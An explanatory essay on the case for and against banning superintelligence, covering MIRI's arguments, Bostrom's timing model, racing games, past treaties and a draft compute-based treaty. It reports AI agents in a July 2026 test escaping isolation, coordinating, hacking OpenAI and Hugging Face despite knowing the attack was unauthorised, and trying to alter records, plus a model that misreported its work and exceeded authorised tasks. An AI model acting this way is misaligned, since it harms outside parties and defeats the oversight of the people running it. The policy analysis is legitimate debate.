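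Engineers usually learn from failures, but MIRI thinks they would have to control a superintelligence on the first critical attempt, because a machine that outwitted them would not let them try again. Tests might not help, since a machine could behave well because it knew it was being watched. MIRI compares such testing to watching someone play a board game to judge whether they would abuse power.

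MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whom MIRI quotes, once suggested 10% over twenty years as a reasonable figure to give governments, and later said he actually thought the risk was above 50%. Nobody calculated these numbers from data, and the spread is a good reason to distrust all of them. But the argument for a ban doesn't depend on a figure as high as 90%, because even a 10% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 830 million deaths on average.

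### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is the later of the two open letters that Sanders's data centre bill quotes. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before there is" both:

- broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and
- strong public buy-in.

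The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 signatures for the statement. The statement's own website has also shown 71,390, which is probably an earlier total and includes 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right.

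People can sign without believing that extinction is likely, because the introduction also mentions economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security risks. The scientific consensus condition addresses the premise that nobody knows how to keep control of a superintelligence. The public buy-in condition separately addresses consent, since people might reasonably refuse a superintelligence even if scientists had shown it to be safe.

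The statement gives no way to measure either condition. A government would have to decide whose agreement counts as a scientific consensus, and MIRI's researchers would presumably be among the last to agree. Public opinion is easier to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling by the Institute in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Polls by campaigners deserve some suspicion, but this gap is large.

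### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. It ran the models as agents, copies that take actions on a computer, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to communicate, got online, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face while looking for help with the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

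Reports disagree about how many agents took part. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* described a single agent. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) mentioned "a combination of OpenAI models" but gave no number. In August METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported METR's findings that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and about 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly. OpenAI said METR's figure was accurate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) wrote of "thousands" of agents, which looks like a loose version of the 1,200. There were far fewer models than agents, because a developer can run many agents from one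 model at once.

GPT-4o had earlier refused to give people tumours for the sake of a cure, which showed that a model can recognise what people would object to. Some of the July agents recognised this too, noting in their written reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, but they continued in order to get the solution. When one agent hesitated over harming an outside company, another sent it a "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

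OpenAI also found that its training had reinforced the agents' habit of looking for ways around the rules. This fits MIRI's claim that training can instil goals nobody chose. In many cases the agents kept attacking for days after they had the answer, because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade it, but the extra effort did not improve their scores.

The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of systems well short of superintelligence. It does not show that such a loss is permanent, since OpenAI stopped the agents and locked the main model away. It also partly supports people who expect developers to learn from small failures, because OpenAI has since increased its monitoring and isolation. MIRI would answer that a much more capable machine might hide its failures. The Washington Examiner reported that some agents tried to delete or alter records of what they had done,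 though they evidently failed to hide it. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

### Lives lost while cures wait

About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to save most of them. Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that building one is therefore more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

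His simplest model compares never launching a superintelligence with launching one today. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

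This holds for any risk below 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the promised benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

A second model allows for waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay, in years, is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

where p0 is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, so that r is 0.105. The best delay is then 9.4 years, as the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* confirm. By that time the risk has fallen to 19%, and about a fifth of the people now alive have died waiting.

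People cite the paper against pauses, although this result supports a long one. But if safety research reduced the risk by only 1% a year, the best choice under the model would be to launch at once, at a risk of 50%, because deaths during the wait would outweigh the reduction in risk.

The model's yearly death rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it has 2.5% of people dying each year from the start. The real figure, based on 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75%, because most people are young and will die decades from now. The model's death count for a short delay is therefore about three times too high. Using 0.75% in the same formula raises the best delay from 9.4 years to about 20 and lowers the risk at launch to about 6%. This is only a rough correction, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages.

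Bostrom also counts only people who are alive now. If extinction matters partly because nobody would live afterwards, a much longer wait could be worthwhile, and he notes that his earlier work reached this conclusion. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he appears to have replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct view, all things considered, but that it may be one part of a more complex view. That position is reasonable, but it makes the 97% figure a poor guide to policy.

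The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A patient decides about their own life, but a company that launched a superintelligence would be deciding for everyone. Even people who stand to gain may not want the gamble. Bostrom says that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. When he adjusted the model to allow for this kind of caution, the best delays did not change dramatically in most cases. Haggstrom, who wrote *Full speed ahead*, is one of the existing people whose interests the model counts. At 58, he fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he reaches 65, and he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent.

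Supporters of a ban can also argue that it need not delay cures, since a narrow ban would still allow AI tools for medicine. Bostrom doubts that systems short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because clinical trials and worldwide distribution take years. But he accepts that it could make sense to wait fifty years for superintelligence if an anti-ageing treatment were clearly on its way without it. The objection that a ban would delay cures is therefore strongest if ordinary AI turns out to be bad at medicine.

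### Joy, Kurzweil and the power to enforce

People had much the same argument in 2000. That April, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. A conversation with Kurzweil had convinced him that superhuman machines might arrive within his lifetime. He worried that the products of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might copy themselves. He also thought that, unlike nuclear weapons, these technologies needed no rare materials or large facilities, so knowledge alone might be enough to use them. Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent.

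Kurzweil replied in *The Singularity Is Near* that relinquishment on that scale would require a totalitarian government and deprive sick and poor people of enormous benefits. He also argued that the least responsible people would continue the work in secret, while everyone else would lack the knowledge to build defences. He pointed to computer viruses, which people had kept under control without banning software.

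Kurzweil and Joy disagreed less than this suggests. Kurzweil accepted narrow bans, such as one on nanotechnology that could copy itself in the natural environment. In October 2005 he and Joy wrote a joint article in the *New York Times* condemning the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Kurzweil also conceded that no purely technical defence would hold against an AI more intelligent than its makers. This weakens his comparison with viruses in the one case where a ban on superintelligence would apply.

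The charge of totalitarianism applied more strongly to Joy's proposal than it does to a ban on superintelligence now. If dangerous work needs only knowledge, enforcing a ban means watching everyone who might have it. A ban on superintelligence could leave ordinary computer users alone if inspectors only had to find large stocks of specialised chips. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that monitoring might begin above eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, equipment that costs roughly a quarter of a million dollars. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on their book's website, describes its numerical limits as best guesses that need further study.

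Better algorithms would make this kind of enforcement more intrusive over time. If software efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. Inspectors would then have to visit ordinary offices as well as data centres. Bostrom warns that a strong enough control apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also warns that an exemption for national security would move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of AI-assisted coups.

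These are serious dangers, but power could also become concentrated without a ban. If a company or government built a superintelligence and kept control of it, the owner might become more powerful than any inspectorate. A ban that applied to armies as well as companies would reduce both dangers if states obeyed it. Kurzweil's warning that work would continue underground is harder to answer, and the answer depends on whether rivals could be stopped.

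### Computing power that piles up

A pause can also make the eventual jump more abrupt. Suppose governments forbid large training runs for five years, but each year the world's stock of AI chips doubles and software efficiency triples. When the pause ends, developers have 32 times as many chips and can do 243 times as much with each, so they have in effect about 7,800 times as much computing power as when it began. Bostrom calls this a compute or algorithm overhang. People would also have missed the chance to get used to the models in between. Bostrom adds that a pause might even last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, when nobody could control them.

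The usual reply to the overhang objection is to restrict chips and research as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes doing so, potentially for decades. This would largely prevent an overhang, so the objection applies to bans without these restrictions. But each added restriction requires more enforcement and gives up more harmless uses of AI. Supporters who answer the overhang objection with a broad ban must also defend that same ban against worries about lost cures and state power.

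They might instead lift the ban in stages, raising the permitted size of training runs a little each year. Developers and governments could then study each generation of systems before the next one is trained. This would make the jump smaller without freezing the chip supply, though somebody would have to resist pressure to raise the limits faster.

### Whether the danger is speculative

Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so every claim about what one would do is an inference from weaker systems or from theory. Kraus (2025) reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the legal website Lawfare under a title that states a common complaint, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Forbidding a whole technology because of an unproven theory would set an unwelcome precedent. Earlier predictions of disaster, including the one about infinite population, were wrong.

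However, extinction isn't unlikely just because the question is unsettled. The objection works against anyone who is 90% sure of extinction, but it doesn't lower the risk to a level that people would accept from a power station or an aircraft. Part of the theory, that AI systems can develop subgoals nobody chose, was also observed in the July incident.

The benefits, such as a 1,400-year lifespan, are just as speculative. Sceptics who doubt that anyone can build a superintelligence soon should expect a strictly defined ban to do very little harm, because it would forbid something they think won't happen soon. They have more reason to object to the accompanying rules on existing models and chips.

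### What an unpredictable future supports

People on both sides argue from the premise that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence would do. Some conclude that nobody should build one, and others that governments should not sacrifice known benefits to prevent an imagined disaster. The premise alone supports neither conclusion, because someone with no idea what lies ahead has no more reason to expect extinction than a cure for cancer.

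The usual argument for caution is the precautionary principle. In the version that governments adopted at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. That version requires an identifiable threat and a cost-effective measure against it. Without those limits, the principle would forbid everything, including a ban, because a ban might prevent the one invention that could stop a future pandemic. So supporters of a ban need some positive reason to think that catastrophe is a real possibility. MIRI tries to give one with its argument about goals, which the July incident slightly strengthens.

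Opponents of a ban also need a further premise, because most of the benefits they call "known" are not. People know the benefits of current AI tools, which a narrow ban would leave alone, but the benefits of superintelligence lie beyond the same prediction limit as its dangers. To count on cures for diseases, opponents have to assume that they can foresee good outcomes better than bad ones, or that people will be able to correct whatever goes wrong. A machine that does what its owners want would probably cure diseases if they asked, but the dispute is about whether anyone can build such a machine.

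Supporters can point out that a legislature can repeal a ban but nobody can reverse an extinction. This is true, and probably the best reason to lean towards caution, though repeal would come too late for anyone who dies during the ban. Bostrom also fears that a temporary ban might become permanent, either because it stigmatised the technology or because the people in charge kept postponing the launch.

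The case for waiting also depends on people learning something in the meantime. Suppose a superintelligence is equally likely to be safe or fatal, and ten years of research would reveal which. Launching now gives everyone an even chance of surviving. If the world waits, about 7% of people die of ordinary causes during those ten years, but the launch goes ahead only if it is safe. If the research would reveal nothing, the survivors would face the same even chance ten years later, and the 7% would have died without getting it.

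Yudkowsky and Soares expect the necessary safety research to take a very long time, and want it done before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them, so he would develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years. A ban that took effect before AGI existed would prevent this. OpenAI learned a lot about its agents by running them, but the agents broke into another company during testing.

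## Whether competition makes a ban impossible

Vinge thought that no ban could work. In 1993 he wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that all advances in automation bring an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so laws against them merely ensure "that someone else will get them first". He also thought competition would favour machines without built-in safety rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able.

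His conclusion needs four premises:

- **Advantage.** Whoever builds the machine first gains something decisive.
- **Persistence.** Rivals would carry on if one country or company stopped.
- **Secrecy.** If everyone agreed to stop, cheats could carry on unnoticed.
- **Numbers.** So many people could build the machine that governments could not stop them all.

Vinge argued only for the advantage, which depends on whether the winner can control the machine. If MIRI is right that nobody could control it, the winner gets nothing that the loser doesn't. Casar made this point at a conference in September 2026, comparing the AI race to a car heading for a cliff, as MeriTalk reported. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that people may overestimate the gain from winning, and that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too.

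But a government that believes it can control a superintelligence will see a prize worth racing for, even if it is wrong.

### A game between two states

A simple game shows how the danger changes the incentives. Two states each choose to halt work on superintelligence or race to build it. If both halt, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. But if either state races, catastrophe follows with probability p, and then each gets −100 instead.

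If the rival halts, a state gets 3 by halting and an average of 5(1 − p) − 100p, or 5 − 105p, by racing. Racing is better if p is below 2/105, or about 1.9%. If the rival races, the state gets an average of −100p by halting and 2(1 − p) − 100p by racing, so racing is better by 2(1 − p), whatever the risk.

| Choices | Average payoff at p = 1% | Average payoff at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 3 | 3 |
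| Race while the rival halts | 3.95 | −5.5 |
| Halt while the rival races | −1 | −10 |
| Both race | 0.98 | −8.2 |

When p is below 1.9%, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is roughly the situation Vinge described.

Above a risk of 1.9%, a state does best to halt if its rival has halted, so mutual halting is stable. Mutual racing is stable too, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The higher the perceived risk, the less sure a state needs to be that its rival will halt before halting is the better choice. It needs to be 95% sure at a risk of 2%, 37% sure at 5%, and 17% sure at 10%.

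*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes leaders of two of the main competitors on whether they would support a joint pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither statement commits its speaker to do anything while other companies are not pausing.

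The payoffs are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on how bad the catastrophe is. If the loss is L instead of 100, the threshold is 2/(5 + L). A loss of 10 raises it to 13%, and a loss of 1,000 lowers it to 0.2%.

The states' choices also depend on how large they think the risk is, and they may disagree. Suppose one government puts the risk at 1% and the other at 10%. The optimistic government races whatever its rival does. The worried one would prefer that both halt, but if it knows that its rival will race, its best option is to race too. So one optimistic government can be enough to start a race that the other thinks is probably a mistake.

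### What the game leaves out

In this game, racing is always the best reply to a rival who races, because the rival has already created the risk and a state that joins in gets a share of the prize without adding to it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more elaborate model in which players also race, however large the shared catastrophe would be.

However, much depends on whether two reckless projects are more dangerous than one, and they probably are. If each racer separately has more than about a 2% chance of causing the catastrophe, a state does better to halt even when its rival races, and mutual halting becomes the only stable outcome.

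In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states in which one may be ahead. They assume that a superintelligence built in a race has a 15% chance of causing catastrophe, and they compare the harm from that catastrophe with the benefit of winning safely. Suppose the states are level, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure how much capability it takes to win. In the model, a mutual pause is then stable once the harm is more than about 1.6 times the benefit. Above about 8.9 times, each state should pause whatever the other does. Human extinction would presumably exceed both thresholds. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses out of caution and the other state races to overtake it.

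This supports a ban less than it seems to, because a state that "pauses" in the model can still win by building a safe superintelligence. If both states pause, they are still developing superintelligence, but carefully, whereas a ban would prevent either from winning.

Both of these games are also played only once, whereas real competitors can watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible whenever the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high, even without a government telling them to. At risk levels in between, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide what it has built, because it can gain a larger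 lead before its rival responds.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that cannot immediately tell whether a rival has stopped racing. If detection is too slow, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. The same thing happens if each firm strongly suspects that the other would never stop. Faster detection does not always help, because it can tempt each firm to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped.

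All of this assumes a state acts as a single player. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president has to win elections every four years, which may reward pursuing a short-term lead over the long-term national interest. They also expect more competitors to make a moratorium harder to sustain.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build AI between any number of teams. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

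Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

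s = μ/(e·n)

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, which means a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the lowest capability to the highest.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
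| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

In this table, more teams and more enmity make disaster more likely, as most people would expect. More surprisingly, so does more knowledge. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's level of safety is its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, e, so a team that is only slightly ahead takes very few precautions.

Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps, but they study a different kind of knowledge from Armstrong and colleagues. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, but can neither agree to slow down nor punish a team that speeds up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can see what a rival is doing and respond to it. Governments that want a ban therefore need to know whether others are complying, and may have some reason not to publicise how close the runner-up is.

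The model assumes that somebody builds the AI, so it cannot show that a ban is impossible. It also treats a disaster as no worse than a bitter rival's success, which makes recklessness look more attractive than it would if disaster meant extinction.

### Earlier bans and pauses

Governments and scientists have restricted dangerous or unwelcome technologies before, sometimes against strong competitive pressure. Five cases bear on Vinge's premises.

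Nuclear weapons are the closest match for the military advantage Vinge had in mind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars all but five of its members from acquiring them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check members' uranium and plutonium against their records. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but today only nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and inspectors learned its size only after the Gulf War of 1991.

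Most of the countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not, although the weapons would have given them an advantage. Many relied on an ally's weapons instead, and some feared sanctions. A ban on superintelligence could track advanced AI chips as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty tracks enriched uranium, since both are hard to make and come from few places. But better software keeps reducing the number of chips a model needs, while the amount of uranium a bomb needs has stayed roughly the same. The treaty also let the strongest powers keep their weapons, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require those leading in AI to give up the most.

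The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the best example in support of Vinge's argument. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then expanded its germ weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

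A great power thus cheated on a vast scale for well over a decade. An AI treaty without inspections would probably lead to similar cheating, because in AI research, as in biology, the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work. Still, the United States did not lose the Cold War, even though it had given up its own germ weapons in 1969. Much less cheating could defeat an AI ban, because a secret superintelligence might be decisive, whereas secret anthrax turned out to be of little use.

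The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has worked best. It phased out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Countries report what they produce and trade, and scientists measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after a crackdown there.

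A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and a few companies now train frontier models. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer members to adapt, and an AI agreement could do the same. However, industry could replace CFCs at a modest cost. AI systems short of superintelligence might be a good enough substitute for a country that wants new medicines, but not for one that wants to dominate its rivals. Countries can also detect CFC emissions by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, but they can't detect a training run that way.

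Dozens of countries banned the cloning of human babies after scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997. No treaty binds them all, and there are no international inspectors, so each country relies on its own laws and the medical profession to enforce the ban. A similar system of national rules and professional norms failed to stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018. But although scientists in China have cloned monkeys, nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. This counts against Vinge's claim that if the singularity can happen, it will. However, a cloned baby gives no country an advantage and most people find the idea repellent, whereas AI has more than a billion users and enormous investment behind it.

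In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to voluntarily pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules graded by risk. Nobody inspected laboratories. Scientists relied on one another and on the agencies that funded them, and as far as anyone knows the pause held.

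AI researchers have also warned about their own field. But the scientists at Asilomar gave up about seven months of work, in a field with hardly any companies, and they expected to resume. The open letter of March 2023 called on AI companies to pause for about as long, and no pause followed.

These cases show that Vinge's rule does not hold for all technologies. They are less encouraging about a ban on superintelligence, because governments rarely try to ban things they badly want, and when they do, the strongest ones tend to exempt themselves. Only the nuclear treaty restricted a technology that gave the kind of advantage Vinge described, and it slowed the spread of the bomb but did not get the powers that already had it to give it up.

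### How close the competitors are

The smaller a country's lead, the sooner its rivals could overtake it if it alone stopped development. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so their lag behind the best closed models roughly measures the American lead over China.

According to a Japanese summary, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, the engineer Sebastian Raschka compared open-weight and proprietary models on a fixed index of benchmark scores. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368, and its predecessor had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 93 days before that date. Counted this way, the gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, and it grows every day until the next open-weight model appears. Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

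Other estimates are somewhat longer. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, in September. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of task that models can complete.

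The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The gap may be smaller on public tests because models train, deliberately or not, on material close to the questions. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*) likewise thought that the original Kimi K3 looked better on benchmarks than in practice, and guessed in July that it was six months behind. All these figures compare models that the public can use, and companies on both sides may have better unreleased ones.

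If every American developer stopped and Chinese developers kept their pace, the Chinese developers would catch up within a few months, or a little under a year by the most cautious estimate. Casar argues that an American pause would slow China too, because Chinese developers train their models partly on the output of American ones. Mowshowitz agrees that Moonshot AI used Claude's output in this way, but thinks it explains only part of Kimi K3's ability. A pause would probably slow China somewhat without stopping it. This is a strong argument against an American ban that no agreement would follow. Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, called it "extremely naive" to expect China to copy such restraint.

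These figures are less useful for judging how many people could build a superintelligence. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but Tom's Hardware reports that the model takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. Most people who have a copy can't run it, let alone train its successor. For now, the serious competitors are a few companies in two countries.

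In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading developer takes the fewest precautions when a few developers are in a close race. With so few developers, an agreement also needs few signatures.

### Restraint while rivals kept going

Competition does not always stop a leading company from holding back a model it could sell. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had done and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised.

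OpenAI had also slowed its research. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training and said its largest planned training run was still on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted this with Meta, which was speeding up. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reported that, a week before shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had entered government websites without permission. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

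According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had lost ground to competitors because of the training pause and had to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to similar standards. Anthropic delayed the start of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

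These decisions show that competition doesn't make all restraint impossible, but a ban would require much more restraint. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, about seven weeks after shelving the earlier model. It also had a commercial reason to wait, since customers don't want an assistant that misleads them about its work. A ban would require the company to go years without a machine that worked very well, while a rival might be building one.

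Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs a United Nations panel on AI, told the UN Security Council that governments should not believe companies that say they are trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, but the product of the companies' own choices, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reported. He is right that people could choose otherwise. But in the two-state game, a state that halts while the other races does worse than if it had raced too, so competitors can still be trapped by one another's choices.

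Governments can change the payoffs. If racing in the same game carries an added penalty of more than 2, halting becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, even with no risk of catastrophe. A government can impose such a penalty on companies within its borders. It can also act more informally. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Competition between American companies is therefore a poor reason for the US government not to pass a ban.

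Competition between states is a better argument that a ban is impossible, because no higher authority can fine the United States or China. Each would have to penalize the other for cheating, for example by withholding chips or trade, and could do so only if it detected the cheating in time.

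## How a global ban could be checked and enforced

The most detailed plan for catching violators in time is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary, and would work mainly by controlling the chips used to train AI models. Scher and colleagues describe the plan as an illustration and say that many of its numbers are guesses.

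The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. The two would form an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus, so each would have a veto. The Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review training runs and police research. Its head could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

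The agreement defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the coalition presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the agreed limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. Inspectors then have to measure computing power, which is much easier than measuring intelligence.

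### How much training would be legal

A common estimate of the computing a training run needs is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to produce its output. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six.

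The agreement would forbid training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which would take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports it in advance, uses only approved techniques and needs the consent of US and Chinese inspectors on site |
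| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

With the same 15 trillion tokens, the largest legal model would have about 11 billion parameters. The limit is well below the compute used in recent training runs. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

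People could keep using existing models, however large. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the limit in mid-2025, and nobody can recall the open-weight ones. The lower limit on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving these models.

### Finding the chips

The agreement measures computing capacity in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to the equipment of a well-funded university laboratory. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely.

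An H100 can perform up to 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. If training uses 40% of that capacity, sixteen chips need about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast, and 50% use, so they get about seven days and two years. On either set of assumptions, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could easily reach 10^22 FLOP, where a permit is required, but would struggle to reach 10^24, where training is banned.

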